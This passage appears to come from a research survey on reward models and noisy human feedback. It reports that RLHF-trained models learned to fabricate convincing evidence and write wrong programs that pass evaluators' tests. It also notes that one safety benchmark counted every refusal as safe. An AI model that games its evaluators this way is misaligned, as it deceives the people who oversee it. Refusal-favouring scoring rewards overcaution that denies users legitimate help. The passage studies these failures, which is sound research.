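| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators stayed careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models' mistakes were harder to find. On the reading task, the models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

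When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and the raters had tight time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current models and better-equipped raters. But a developer who relied on the raters' approval would have concluded that all three policies had improved.

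Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not help if the judge learned from similarly biased choices. Suppose training lowers an answer's true quality by 0.2 but adds padding that raters overvalue by 0.5. A judge with the same bias would score the new answer 0.3 higher and prefer it to the original 57% of the time, but unbiased raters would prefer it only 45% of the time. If a debiasing method instead raised quality by 0.1 without adding padding, the judge would prefer its answers to the originals only 52% of the time, so it would rank the better method lower.

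Gold-model experiments also can't reveal a bias that the gold model shares with people. A judge with different training helps somewhat, as PaLM 2 did in the ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Adjusting for style corrects only for the features that someone has thought to measure. A judge's rules can also favor one kind of policy. The *CleanRM* safety tests, for example, counted every refusal as safe, which favors policies that refuse often.

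The results in *R-Align* show how much the type of test matters. The next table gives the average scores of Qwen3 8B policies on five benchmarks with answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and separately on three conversational benchmarks graded by AI judges.

| Reward model used in training | Checkable answers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
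| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to choose correctly | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, also trained to give the right reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

All the improvement came from the AI-judged benchmarks. Training the reward model on reasons reduced the loss on checkable tasks, which is good evidence for the method. The large conversational gains may also be real, since the training prompts came from chatbot conversations. But these scores alone can't separate more helpful answers from a style that both the reward model and the judges rate highly.

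### How closely artificial flips resemble real errors

Most experiments on noisy labels randomly flip labels in existing data. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to another. Random flips are a fair model of the noise from misclicks and inattentive raters, but they don't imitate the subjectivity or the differences between raters.

Random flips are harsher than real errors in one respect. They reverse obvious comparisons as often as close ones, and a wrong label on an obvious comparison has the most influence under the ordinary loss. A dataset with 25% random flips may therefore damage a reward model more than one in which people mislabeled 25% of the pairs, mostly close ones. Methods that limit the influence of wrong labels on obvious pairs may then look more useful than they would be in practice. Drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry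 model avoids this problem, but like random flips, it produces errors that don't favor any feature of the answers.

Random flips are also easier to overcome than shared errors, because the better answer still wins most of its comparisons. In the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. They were judging single answers rather than comparing them, but the results show that people can be wrong more than half the time on particular kinds of answers, which no correction for random flips allows for.

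The error rate also changed during training in the reading task, whereas ε in a flip experiment stays the same however the policy changes. People approved more wrong answers after training because the policy had learned to make its errors more convincing. A method that estimated every error rate correctly on the original data would therefore have outdated estimates by the end of training. Checking new labels in each round would help, but only if the checkers could find errors that ordinary raters miss.

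The more realistic simulations, such as those by Xu and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, make errors depend on the answers, but a formula still generates them. A harder test would use real mistakes. Researchers could give people little time to compare answers to questions whose correct answers are known, train reward models on those choices with and without each robust method, and measure how often the resulting policies answer correctly. They could then repeat the test with the same number of errors placed at random. If a method helped only with the random errors, its success with artificial flips would not carry over to the mistakes people make.
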